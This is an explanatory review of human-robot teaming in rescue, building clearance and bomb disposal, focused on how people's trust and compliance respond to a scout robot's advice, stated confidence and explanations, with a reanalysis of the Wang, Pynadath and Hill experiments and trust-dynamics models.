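# Human-robot teams in search and rescue, building clearance and bomb disposal: trust, autonomy and wrong advice

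## The tasks, the levels of autonomy and the meaning of trust

In a human-robot team, at least one person and at least one robot work towards the same goal. Fire services, police forces, armies and demining organisations use such teams mainly to send a machine into places that might kill a person. Most of the machines are small tracked or wheeled vehicles with a camera and sometimes an arm, though walking robots and drones have come into use more recently. One of the first widely known deployments was in the rubble of the World Trade Center in September 2001. People remain in these teams because the robots still make errors in perception and judgement, so every team has to decide how much work to give the robot and how far to trust its reports.

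### Four jobs

Urban search and rescue means finding and freeing people trapped under collapsed buildings. The robot carries cameras and other sensors into gaps in the rubble. People steer it, read the pictures, decide where to dig and do the digging. Crews often put two people on one robot, one to drive and one to look for signs of a survivor. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) reports that robots at the World Trade Center went 5 to 20 metres into the pile, compared with 2 metres for a camera on a pole, and entered spaces that were on fire or too small for a person or a dog. They found many sets of remains and no survivors. After an apartment tower collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, an expert at the site observed that robots can enter parts of a building that are still standing but unsafe (Texas A&M Engineering, 2021). That spares responders the risk and the time needed to shore up the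 structure.

A person trapped under the rubble may die if the team overlooks a sign of life, and a rescuer may be hurt after crawling into a space that looked sound in the robot's pictures. Rescue work is dangerous even without robots. When a building in Brooklyn collapsed in November 2026 and killed eight people, three firefighters were among the 17 injured, according to Police1's *NYPD officers, FDNY firefighters search rubble after Brooklyn building collapse kills 8* (2026).

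In building clearance, soldiers or police search rooms that may hold armed people or other threats. The robot goes in first as a scout. In the simulation in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), it carries a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that can detect gunmen and a microphone, and it tells its human teammate whether the building seems safe. The teammate then decides whether to put on protective gear before going in to search the building in detail. If the robot has missed a gunman, the teammate gets shot. In a real town, a false report of a gunman could also endanger an innocent occupant.

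Explosive ordnance disposal is the work of making bombs and unexploded munitions safe. The robot drives up to a suspicious object and sends camera images to the operator, who stays at a distance, judges what the object is and controls nearly every movement of the robot. The robot can move the object, open it or fire a disruptor to break it apart before it can go off. When the robot cannot finish the job, a technician in a protective suit may have to walk up to the device. A mistake about what is inside would endanger the technician first, then anyone still nearby.

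In mine clearance, the robot carries a detector, typically a metal detector or ground-penetrating radar, and marks the spots where something may be buried. A deminer then uncovers each spot or destroys the object in place. A mine that the detector misses can injure the deminer, or a farmer or child years later, when people believe the land is clear. If the robot marks a harmless object, such as a nail, the deminer loses the time it takes to dig it up.

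### From teleoperation to full autonomy

A robot's level of autonomy is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting it does without a person. The lowest level is teleoperation, in which a person controls every movement from a distance, usually with a joystick and a video feed. Robots for bomb disposal, search and rescue and nuclear decommissioning were still mostly teleoperated when *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) surveyed the field, because autonomous methods were not robust enough for cluttered, unpredictable places. The robots' interfaces had changed little in over 30 years. Teleoperation is also difficult in these places because rubble and thick concrete weaken the radio link, a cable can snag, and a camera mounted on the robot gives a restricted view with poor depth.

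One level up, the operator sets a goal and the robot works out the movements. In the system that Chiou and colleagues built, the operator clicks on a point on a map, and the robot plans a path there and avoids obstacles on the way. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* places search and rescue at about this level, which it calls semi-autonomy. It places programs written for a long stretch of work at a higher level, such as the instructions engineers send a Mars rover for a full day. Full autonomy is the highest level. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), a study of military human-robot teams, describes a range from manual control, through a stage at which the person can veto the robot's choice, to one at which the person is at most informed of it.

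As a robot's level of autonomy rises, the orders a person gives it can broaden from a single action ("go left") to a standard procedure ("search this area in the usual pattern") to only a goal. A robot that has only a goal can adapt when a corridor is blocked. It can also do something its teammates did not expect, and they may be unable to tell whether it has found a better route or made a mistake.

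Shared control and variable autonomy do not fit on a single scale of autonomy levels. In shared control, person and robot contribute to the same movement at the same time. In an example from *Model-Augmented Haptic Telemanipulation*, a person moves an object with a remote arm while the robot keeps the object at the right angle. In variable autonomy, the level can change during the mission, for example from joystick to map-clicking when the operator has to stop and brief a commander. The design is human-initiative if only the operator may change the level, and mixed-initiative if the robot may change it too. *Model-Augmented Haptic Telemanipulation* uses "mixed initiative" as another name for the whole family of shared methods, whereas Chiou and colleagues keep it for systems in which both sides have authority to switch. The narrower sense is more useful for questions of safety because it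 specifies who can take control from whom.

Much has improved since 2016, though unevenly. At a national competition in Guangzhou in October 2026, robot dogs located trapped people through thick smoke and demolition robots moved along narrow pipes to clear a route, according to People's Daily Online's *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou* (2026). A competition course is easier than a real collapse, however. *Lessons from the Field* (2026), a report on a robot deployment in an industrial emergency, describes research robots that explore under supervision or help with steering and gripping, and finds a significant gap between these and the robots on sale. Robin Murphy told Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025) that her group had at first assumed its robots would all be autonomous, but found that operations have to be cooperative because disasters vary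 too much for anyone to simulate their full range.

### Robots that act and robots that advise

Scales of autonomy mostly rank robots by what they do, which makes them a poor guide to a robot whose main product is a recommendation. In building clearance, a scout robot may drive itself, scan the rooms and reach a verdict without help, yet have no authority over whether anyone enters. One way to capture this difference is to rate each stage of the work separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, a 2026 interview study, uses such stages together with a ten-level scale. At level 1 the machine offers no assistance; at level 5 it may suggest an action but never carries it out without human consent. A scout robot can be near the top of the scale for gathering and analysing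 information but at level 5 or below for the decision to enter.

Robots that act and robots that advise also fail differently. A robot that acts wrongly can do harm directly, as when its arm tips a bomb over or its tracks bring down loose rubble. Wrong advice does harm only if a person follows it, so the person has a chance to catch the error if there is other evidence, such as a noise behind the door. The robot's error rate is therefore not enough to predict how many people will get hurt. That also depends on how often people follow the advice and whether they follow bad advice as readily as good.

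Many robots both act and advise. A search robot acts when it picks its own route through a building, and advises when it reports that a room is empty. A team can sensibly let it choose the route and still send someone to check the room.

### Trust and compliance

Experimenters can count compliance, the share of the robot's recommendations that a person follows, but they mostly measure trust, which is an attitude, by questionnaire. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which later work on robots draws on heavily, defined trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic system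 but not use it, either because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on seems more trouble than it is worth.

Kox and colleagues define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable and to act on the agent's recommendations, which Lee and See would classify as an intention rather than as trust. Under either definition, a person can trust a robot but ignore its recommendation, or distrust it but follow the recommendation.

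In building clearance, people can follow a robot's advice without trusting it. A soldier who thinks the robot is nearly useless may still put on armour when it reports danger, because doing so takes only a minute. Leaving the armour off when the same robot reports "safe" requires trust. Compliance pooled across both kinds of advice can therefore be high even among people who have little trust in the robot. Wang and colleagues measured trust and compliance separately, using survey questions about the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity for trust and a count of followed recommendations for compliance.

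The standard terms for relying on automation too much or too little, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance, in which people stop monitoring the machine properly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect of a machine that would have helped, and Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause. They use a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers introduce automation without regard to its effect on human performance. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automatic navigation malfunctioned. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

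Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of them. In experiments, researchers usually infer overtrust or undertrust from people relying on the robot more or less than its reliability warrants. Calibrated trust in a robot that performs poorly is low, so an increase in trust is not by itself evidence of improvement.

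Lee and See add two refinements that matter for robots with several sensors. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with a robot's capability. A person with poor resolution trusts a robot that is right 95 percent of the time about as much as one that is right 70 percent of the time. Functional specificity is how far a person's trust distinguishes between parts of the machine. If a robot's camera is broken but its chemical sensor works, a person should believe what it reports about gas but not what it reports about gunmen. Researchers cannot tell from a single questionnaire score for "trust in the robot" whether a person understands this.

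### Misses, false alarms and the price of a precaution

An adviser that sorts places into safe and dangerous can fail to report a danger (a miss) or report one that is not there (a false alarm). To compare these errors, one needs to know what is lost by acting on the advice. Meteorologists worked out the arithmetic long ago for storm and frost warnings.

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L, and let p be the chance that the danger is present, given everything the person knows, including the robot's report. With the precaution, the person pays C whatever happens. Without it, the person pays L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages out at pL. The precaution is the cheaper choice when C is less than pL, that is, when

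p > C/L.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 whenever they run up the hill, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, the ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is $60/$600, or 0.1. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10 percent likely, even though up to nine in ten of his cries might be false.

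The simulated building search has the same structure. Protective gear takes about 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off, so C is 60 seconds. A teammate who meets danger without gear dies in the simulation, and the team must search the whole town again from the start. If that restart throws away ten minutes (an assumed figure, since the loss depends on how far the team had got), L is 600 seconds and C/L is again 0.1. The time lost in a building, for a person who follows the robot's advice, is then:

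| Robot's report | Danger present | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous", so gear on | 60 s | 60 s (false alarm) |
| "Safe", so gear off | 600 s (miss) | 0 s |

A false alarm wastes 60 seconds (60 − 0) compared with correct advice about the same building, and a miss wastes 540 seconds (600 − 60), nine times as much.

When the gunman is real, the loss is a life, and C/L for a minute spent putting on body armour is close to zero. But a rescue crew may spend hours shoring up a wall before entering while someone under the rubble is dying, so both C and L can include lives. The ratio has to be worked out for each job, and two robots with the same overall accuracy can differ greatly in value if one's errors are misses and the other's are false alarms.

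The rule also shows when a person should disregard a report of "safe". In one sample message from the building-search study, the robot says that its image processing misses armed gunmen 30 percent of the time. Suppose this robot never raises a false alarm, and 30 percent of the buildings in a town hold gunmen. Of every 100 buildings, it will report 79 as safe, including 9 that hold gunmen. The chance of a gunman behind a "safe" report is therefore 9/79, or about 11 percent, which is above the 10 percent threshold, so the gear should stay on. In a town where 20 percent of buildings hold gunmen, the same report from the same robot leaves a risk of 6/86, or about 7 percent, and the gear can come off. The right response depends on the base rate, meaning how common the danger is to begin with, so a person who complied every time would be wrong to do so in the first town.

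Base rates also explain why a well-designed warning system can look bad to its users. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, works through a hazard that occurs on one day in 30, with C/L at 0.1 and a forecasting system of moderate skill. The average loss is lowest when the system gives a false alarm on about 8 percent of the harmless days. Because harmless days are so numerous, Stephenson's formulas imply that about five warnings in six are false, and the system still misses more than half of the real events. Someone who cares more about avoiding an unusually bad month than about keeping the average loss low should accept false alarms on about 23 percent of harmless days in order to catch roughly three quarters of the events. Both percentages of harmless days depend on the system's assumed skill. Some authors use "false alarm rate" to mean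 the share of harmless cases that set off a warning, as here, while others, including Roulston and Smith, use it to mean the share of warnings that prove false.

All this assumes that people do what the warning recommends. Parasuraman and Riley observed that designers often set the trade-off between false alarms and omissions without considering the base rate, and that users then neglect the system. Roulston and Smith add this reaction to the formula. If people act on a warning only with probability q, the expected cost after a warning is qC + (1 − q)pL, and if q falls as false alarms accumulate, people may ignore a warning issued at the C/L threshold. In their simplest case, every forecast probability is equally common, compliance rises in direct proportion to the warning threshold, and the precaution costs almost nothing. The best threshold is then about 58 percent, whereas the C/L rule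 would put it close to zero. The size of this shift depends on a guess about human behaviour, and they concede that the real relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood.

They prefer instead to give people the probability and let them compare it with their own C/L. A forecaster who issues a warning without a probability has assumed what the precaution is worth to the listener and how many false alarms the listener will tolerate. The designer of a robot that reports only "safe" or "dangerous" makes the same assumptions about the person at the door.

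## A scout robot that tells a soldier whether a building is safe

Wang and colleagues, from the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory, built a building-search simulation to test whether people make better decisions when the robot tells them more than whether a building is safe. The simulation runs in a web browser. The robot reports on each building in a short text message, and the person finds out whether the report was right only after going in. Time is short and the protective gear is slow to put on, so wearing it into every building isn't practical.

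The group has published work on this simulation since 2015. Most of the studies include a robot whose only fault is a camera that does not detect gunmen. That robot never raises a false alarm, but it sometimes reports that a building is safe when gunmen are inside.

### From sensor readings to advice

The robot runs on a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model for choosing actions without seeing the whole situation. "Partially observable" means that the robot never learns directly whether a building is dangerous. It has only sensor readings, which can be wrong. "Markov" means that what happens next depends on the present situation and the action taken, and on nothing earlier. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, list the parts of the model and the kind of sentence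 that the robot can generate from each:

| Part of the model | In the building search | What the robot can report from it |
|---|---|---|
| State (S) | Positions, hidden threats, the teammate's health, time used | How sure it is that the building is safe |
| Actions (A) | Move on; declare a building safe or dangerous | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| Transition probabilities (P) | How likely each declaration is to end in injury | The chance of injury without gear |
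| Observations (Ω) | Readings from the chemical sensor, camera and microphone | "My sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
| Observation probabilities (O) | How often each sensor gives each reading | How often its camera misses gunmen |
| Reward (R) | Points for finishing the search and for the teammate's health, minus points for time | That gear is needed, and will cause a delay |

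At a new building the robot starts with a belief, which in this field means a probability for each possible state. It takes its readings and updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a state ∝ old belief in it × chance of these readings in that state

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot scales the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

The following example of the update uses invented numbers. Suppose that 100 of 400 buildings hold gunmen. The robot assumes that its camera misses gunmen 20 percent of the time and never detects any who are not there. It also assumes that its microphone picks up suspicious conversation in 90 percent of the buildings with gunmen and 10 percent of the others. At one building, the camera detects nobody but the microphone picks up suspicious conversation. Under the robot's assumptions, this would happen in 18 of the 100 buildings with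 gunmen (90 percent of the 20 where the camera misses them) and in 30 of the other 300. The robot therefore calculates a 37.5 percent chance of gunmen (18/48) and a 62.5 percent chance that the building is safe. If the conversation were friendly instead, the counts would be 2 and 270, and the calculated chance that the building is safe would be more than 99 percent.

If the camera is broken, the robot has counted a worthless reading as evidence. Judging by the suspicious talk alone, there would be 90 buildings with gunmen and 30 without, a 75 percent chance of danger. The simulated robot's model could not represent a failed sensor, so the robot kept using the camera, although the conflict between camera and microphone lowered its confidence.

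The robot looks a few steps ahead and predicts the likely results of each declaration. If it says "safe", the teammate will probably go in without gear and lose health if there is a threat, while "dangerous" will probably lose the teammate time. The robot weights each outcome by its belief, adds up the rewards and makes the declaration with the higher total. This is like comparing C with pL for the storm warnings, but with the designer's reward weights in place of C and L. If the designer lowers the weight on the teammate's health, the robot will call riskier buildings safe in order to finish sooner.

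Finally, the robot fills in a sentence template. A stated confidence of 63 percent is the probability the robot assigns to its verdict being correct, and it doesn't show which sensor led to the doubt.

### The 2016 study

Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and analysed data from 140 after removing incomplete records. Three participants had training in reconnaissance or search and rescue, and one was on active military service. Each person carried out three missions of eight buildings with one of six robots. The robot was either faultless or had the broken camera, which caused about one in six of its recommendations to be wrong. It gave its recommendation alone, with a confidence level, or with what its three sensors had detected.

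With the faulty robot, the averages were:

| | Verdict only | With sensor readings | With stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Feeling of understanding its decisions (1–7) | 3.66 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Compliance | 74.2% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 93.7% | 97.1% |

Both explanations improved every measure except compliance, where the differences were not statistically significant. With the faultless robot, the explanations did not significantly change any measure. People still went against 7 to 12 percent of its recommendations, even though all of them were right. Teams with a faultless robot that explained nothing completed 77.4 percent of their missions, a smaller share than teams with a faulty robot that stated its confidence. But the groups were small (30 and 19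 people), and the study does not report a test of that difference.

People rated their trust in the faulty robot that stated its confidence at 6.15 out of 7, and their trust in the faultless robot at 6.18. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot because its explanations made it useful. That is reasonable, since a verdict with a stated confidence is more informative than a verdict alone. But the ratings have poor resolution, in Lee and See's sense, because a robot that misses gunmen scored almost the same as one that never errs.

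Not every explanation helped. *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) describes the group's first round of testing, a pilot with 121 online participants in which the robot reported only on its chemical sensor and its camera. People said they understood the robot better, but they did not complete more missions. The companion paper of 2016, which covers an overlapping set of 202 people, puts mission success with the faulty robot at 43.0 percent with this explanation and 52.2 percent with none. A camera that cannot see gunmen always reports "no gunmen", so even people who had worked out that it was broken could not tell which buildings needed gear. Once the robot also reported what its microphone had picked up, people could correct its reasoning by putting on the gear whenever they read of a suspicious conversation.

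Two features of the recruitment weaken the comparison between 52.2 and 97.1 percent. According to Wang and colleagues in the companion paper, the people who received no explanation took part in the first round and those whose robot stated its confidence took part in the second, so participants were not assigned to robots purely at random. Also, all the incomplete records came from people who received explanations. If less attentive participants gave up when they had more to read, those who stayed would have done better even if the explanations did not help.

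### Cadets with an 80 percent reliable robot

The group's next experiment avoided both problems by having each person work with robots of both kinds. *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018) analysed data from 61 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who took part for course credit and averaged 19 years old. Each cadet did eight missions of 15 buildings, every time with a robot introduced as new. The robots differed in three ways. Half stated their confidence, half admitted each mistake and promised to learn from it, and half looked like dogs. The researchers varied the order of the robots from cadet to cadet.

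Gear now took 20 seconds to put on and 20 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it cost a three-minute penalty instead of a restart, and the cadet had ten minutes to get through the whole town. Every robot was right about 12 of the 15 buildings. The results per mission were:

| | Verdict only | With stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69.0% | 85.1% |
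| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Feeling of understanding its decisions (1–7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Correctly naming the faulty part (0–1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |

A cadet who obeyed every message would have decided correctly 80 percent of the time. Cadets who received only the robot's verdict did worse than that, and cadets who also received its confidence in the verdict did better.

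These averages are enough to work out how many wrong recommendations people followed, provided that a "correct" decision means wearing gear in a dangerous building and not in a safe one. The companion paper of 2016 states this definition outright. The 2018 paper describes a correct decision as one "ending in safety", but that cannot include wearing gear needlessly. Only four of the 15 buildings in each town were dangerous, so if needless gear counted as correct, nobody could score below 11/15, or 73 percent, and the cadets averaged 69. The 2016 results for the faultless robot also fit this definition, because the rates of compliance and correct decisions are identical in all three groups (93.4, 93.0 and 87.8 percent).

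Let r be the number of right recommendations that a cadet followed, out of 12, and w the number of wrong ones, out of 3. A decision is correct if the cadet follows right advice or rejects wrong advice. For the verdict-only robots,

r + w = 0.893 × 15 = 13.4

r + (3 − w) = 0.690 × 15 = 10.35

Solving these, and doing the same for the robots that stated their confidence, gives:

| Average per mission | Verdict only | With stated confidence |
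|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Right recommendations rejected, of 12 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The figures are approximate, since the unrounded value of w for the verdict-only robots is 3.02, slightly above the possible maximum, but the pattern is clear. When the robot did not state its confidence, cadets followed nearly all of its wrong advice and rejected some of its right advice. When it did, they caught about two of the three errors and did not become more suspicious of the rest of its advice.

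### What the advice was worth

The C/L rule puts the threshold for wearing gear in the cadets' game at 40/180, or about 22 percent. Four of the 15 buildings were dangerous, a risk of 27 percent, so under the rule someone without a robot should wear gear in every building. But at 40 seconds per building, that would take the whole ten minutes and leave no time to search.

Pynadath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams*, go through the same experiment building by building. In the second mission, for instance, the robot correctly reported chemicals in one building with 86 percent confidence, and missed gunmen in three others, calling each of them safe with 63 percent confidence. Its other 11 reports were all "safe", all right, and all at 96 or 97 percent. Different rules for that town would have cost a cadet the following time:

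| Rule | Buildings entered in gear | Injuries | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wear gear | 0 | 4 | 720 s |
| Always wear gear | 15 | 0 | 600 s |
| Obey every recommendation | 1 | 3 | 580 s |
| Do the opposite if confidence is below 90% | 3 | 1 | 300 s |
| Do the opposite if confidence is below 80% | 4 | 0 | 160 s |

An 80 percent reliable robot that gave only verdicts was thus almost useless. Obeying it saved 20 seconds compared with wearing gear everywhere, and the mission was almost certain to fail either way. When the same robot also stated its confidence, it saved another seven minutes.

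The table also casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the cadets overtrusted the verdict-only robots. They inferred this because compliance (89.3 percent) was higher than reliability (80 percent), and they concluded that stated confidence corrected the overtrust by bringing compliance down to 78.9 percent. But matching compliance to reliability does not help a cadet who cannot tell which advice is wrong. A cadet who rejected three recommendations at random would have complied 80 percent of the time but made the correct decision only 68 percent of the time. When a robot said only "safe", the risk was 3/14, or 21 percent. This was just under the threshold, so full compliance was narrowly the best policy available. The cadets' main problem was that they had too little information.

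Given the game's time penalties, the robot should not have called those three buildings safe. A robot that is 63 percent sure a building is safe puts the chance of danger at 37 percent, well above the 22 percent limit implied by those penalties. Its reward weights evidently allowed too much risk. With better weights, it would have reported danger in all three buildings despite the broken camera, and nobody would have needed to interpret a percentage. Because the robot stated its confidence, the cadets could compensate for its badly set threshold.

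Many managed it. The researchers matched each mission to the nearest of four typical patterns of behaviour:

| Nearest pattern | Verdict only | With stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed every recommendation | 160 missions | 10 missions |
| Wore gear only where there was danger | 9 | 146 |
| Went against the robot whenever it was under 90% sure | 1 | 58 |
| Never wore gear | 76 | 34 |

No cadet got every building right with a robot that gave only a verdict, and the nine missions that came close did so by luck. When the robot also stated its confidence, cadets got every building right in 108 missions. In the 58 missions in the third row, cadets misread the percentage by applying one cut-off to both kinds of message. When the robot was 86 percent sure of danger, they treated the warning as doubtful and went in without gear. Given the consequences of each mistake, cadets should use two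 cut-offs. They should take off their gear only if the robot reports "safe" and is at least 78 percent sure, but wear it when the robot reports danger, even if it is only 30 percent sure.

The experiment made the percentages unusually easy to use. Every wrong recommendation came with a confidence below 80 percent and every right one with a higher figure, so a cadet could learn within a mission or two that a low number meant an error. If a real robot gave an accurate confidence of 63 percent, it would be right in 63 of 100 such cases, and no cut-off would separate its good advice from its bad as reliably. A robot could also give wrong advice with high confidence, for example when its camera is broken and the gunmen keep quiet. The gain from 69 to 85 percent is therefore probably close to the most that stating confidence can achieve.

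### Low trust with high compliance

The cadets followed 89.3 percent of the recommendations from robots that they rated 2.99 out of 7. Wang and colleagues explain that people relied on the robot, got hurt three times in a mission and then gave it a low rating. If so, the rating reflects the mission just finished and is weak evidence of what the cadet was thinking at the door.

Earlier data from the group support this. *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2017) covers 105 online participants who had worked with the faulty robot. After the third mission, trust correlated at 0.54 with the share of correct decisions and at only 0.28 with compliance. The highest trust ratings came from people who ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next one, which was right. People who had followed the robot's advice into danger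 trusted it no more than people who had ignored it throughout.

A cadet could score high on compliance without relying on the robot. The robot said "safe" 14 times out of 15 in each town, so a cadet who ignored it and never touched the gear would score 93 percent. Nearly a third of the verdict-only missions most closely matched this pattern.

A later analysis by the same group, *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), gives another reason for caution about the questionnaires. It compared people who had received identical advice from identical robots and differed only in how well they had used it. For each additional correct decision a person made, their rating of the robot's benevolence was about 0.1 points higher on the seven-point scale, so part of the rating reflected the person's own success. The evidence was weaker for ratings of ability, the kind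 the cadet study used.

### Knowing when without knowing why

After each mission the cadets had to name the parts of the robot that needed repair. They were right 41 percent of the time with robots that gave only a verdict and 28 percent of the time with robots that also stated their confidence, although they felt they understood the robots that stated their confidence better. Wang and colleagues suspect that cadets who were given a percentage stopped wondering where it came from, while the others had to work out the pattern of errors. The scoring may also have been imperfect, because the study describes the faulty part as the "audio/video processing units", whereas Pynadath and colleagues state that the microphones worked perfectly.

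The cadets did not need to know about the camera to make the decision at the door, but they would need to know about it if something changed. A team that has traced the errors to the camera can repair it, send a second robot or check for gunmen by other means. If the team has learned only to ignore the robot when its confidence is below 80 percent, it has no such options, and its rule will fail if the next fault does not lower the robot's confidence. The result also casts doubt on the group's 2016 method, which measured understanding only by asking people whether they understood.

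### Promises to improve

Half of the robots responded to each mistake by admitting it and making a promise, such as "I will update my algorithms when we return to base after the mission." This had no significant effect on trust, compliance, correct decisions or understanding. Robots that gave only a verdict scored slightly higher on trust if they made the promise (3.13 against 2.86), but the interaction fell just short of statistical significance. When the robot stated its confidence, the promise made no difference.

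The promise had little chance to work in this experiment, because each robot served for one mission and promised to change afterwards, so no cadet ever saw it change. Pynadath and colleagues also found three cadets who made no errors when the robot stated its confidence without a promise, but made errors when it added one. Three people are weak evidence, but the researchers sensibly concluded that a robot should not promise to learn unless it can.

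After the first mission, the cadets trusted the dog-like robots less than the machine-like ones (3.58 against 4.39), but from the second mission on the difference was no longer significant.

### Participants and stakes

Every participant in these studies was an online worker or a student. The cadets are closer to the intended users, but only three had any training in reconnaissance or search and rescue. They also needed practice at the game. The number who completed a mission without an error rose from nine in the first mission to 19 in the seventh.

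In the simulation, danger meant only a time penalty, measured in minutes. Three cadets never wore gear, and Pynadath and colleagues attributed this to motivation, because sitting through the real wait for the gear bothered the cadets more than a penalty in the game. A soldier facing real gunmen would probably accept a 20-second delay to put on armour even if the suspicion of danger were much smaller. The simulation can show whether people are able to use a robot's stated confidence to find its errors, but it is a poor guide to how often soldiers would obey the robot.

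### A robot that learns

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (Pynadath, Gurney and Wang, 2022) describes the group's next version of the robot, which used reinforcement learning instead of a fixed decision model. The robot adjusted its rules for giving advice after seeing how each recommendation turned out. Online participants searched 45 buildings in a single mission. One robot gave only its verdict, another added the sensor reading behind it, and a third also reported what it had learned from its mistakes, including whether it would give the same advice again on the same readings.

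Gurney and colleagues report that people who received both explanations complied more and made more correct decisions than the other two groups. This seemed to be mainly because they followed the advice to leave the gear off, which is the riskier advice to accept. Explaining only the decision was not enough to produce these gains. Unlike the cadets' robots, this one described a change already made and could show it in the next building. That may be why the explanations worked, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. For example, this robot erred less often, making five mistakes in 45 buildings, two of them deadly.

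Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, reexamined the data from the 2016, cadet and learning-robot experiments to see why some people comply more than others. Before the missions, participants had filled in a 12-item questionnaire about how readily they trust other people. It did not predict compliance in the first two experiments, and in the third the more trusting people complied less. Whether a person followed the robot's first recommendation predicted compliance better in all three. With the learning robot, participants who followed it complied about 12 percentage points more often in the remaining 44 buildings. Among the cadets, the difference was about 4 points.

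## A robot that predicts whether its advice will be followed

Researchers at the University of Michigan and the US Air Force Research Laboratory have tried a robot adviser that continually estimates how much a person trusts it, predicts whether the person will follow a recommendation, and uses that prediction to choose what to recommend. Engineers call this trust-aware planning. The scout robots in the cadet study gave the same advice regardless of whether the cadet would follow it.

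The group adapted Wang and colleagues' building search. A soldier works through a town with a drone, which scans each site and reports the chance that gunmen are inside. A separate program, the recommender, then advises the soldier whether to send an armoured robot in first. Deploying the robot takes about 15 seconds, and a soldier who meets a gunman without it loses 5 points of health. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) describes missions of 40 sites, 23 of them with threats, and a 25-minute limit. Sending the robot in everywhere would take ten of those minutes, and never sending it would lose the soldier 115 points of health. The C/L rule gives no single answer because C is measured in seconds and L in points of health, and people differ in how many seconds they would give up to save a point.

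### A running tally of successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, based their model of trust on three findings from earlier experiments. Trust depends heavily on what it was a moment before, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it settles down as a person gains experience with the same machine. The model treats trust, t, as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on two positive numbers:

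t ~ Beta(α, β), with mean α/(α + β)

Here α is a tally of good experience and β is a tally of bad experience. Each success adds an amount s to α, and each failure adds an amount f to β. Both tallies start above zero because people have some opinion of a robot before they see it work. Large starting values describe someone whose opinion is hard to shift.

Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, use this formula to get from trust to behaviour:

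chance of compliance = t + (1 − t)q

The person takes the advice with probability t. Otherwise, the person decides alone and chooses the recommended action with probability q. The better that action looks to the person, the higher q is.

As an illustration, suppose that α starts at 8 and β at 2, that each failure adds 2 to β, and that the person is inclined against the advice, so that q is 0.3:

| Failures so far | α | β | Mean trust | Chance of compliance |
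|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Compliance falls more slowly than trust because even a person with no trust would follow the robot's recommendation 30 percent of the time. Each failure also lowers trust by less than the one before. But if each success adds 1 to α, the robot needs 24 successes in a row to bring mean trust back to 0.8.

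In the long run, mean trust in a robot that is right with probability r settles at rs/(rs + (1 − r)f), where s and f are the weights given to each success and failure. If failures count twice as much as successes, trust in a robot that is right 80 percent of the time settles at about 0.67. If trust is read as an expected success rate, someone whose trust follows this model will end up trusting the robot less than its record justifies.

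Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had each worked with four simulated surveillance drones for 100 trials. The model received a person's first ten trust ratings and one in every ten after that. Its typical error in predicting the ratings was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. It fitted most people well, but some people's trust swung too widely to predict, and four people reported almost no trust regardless of what the drones did.

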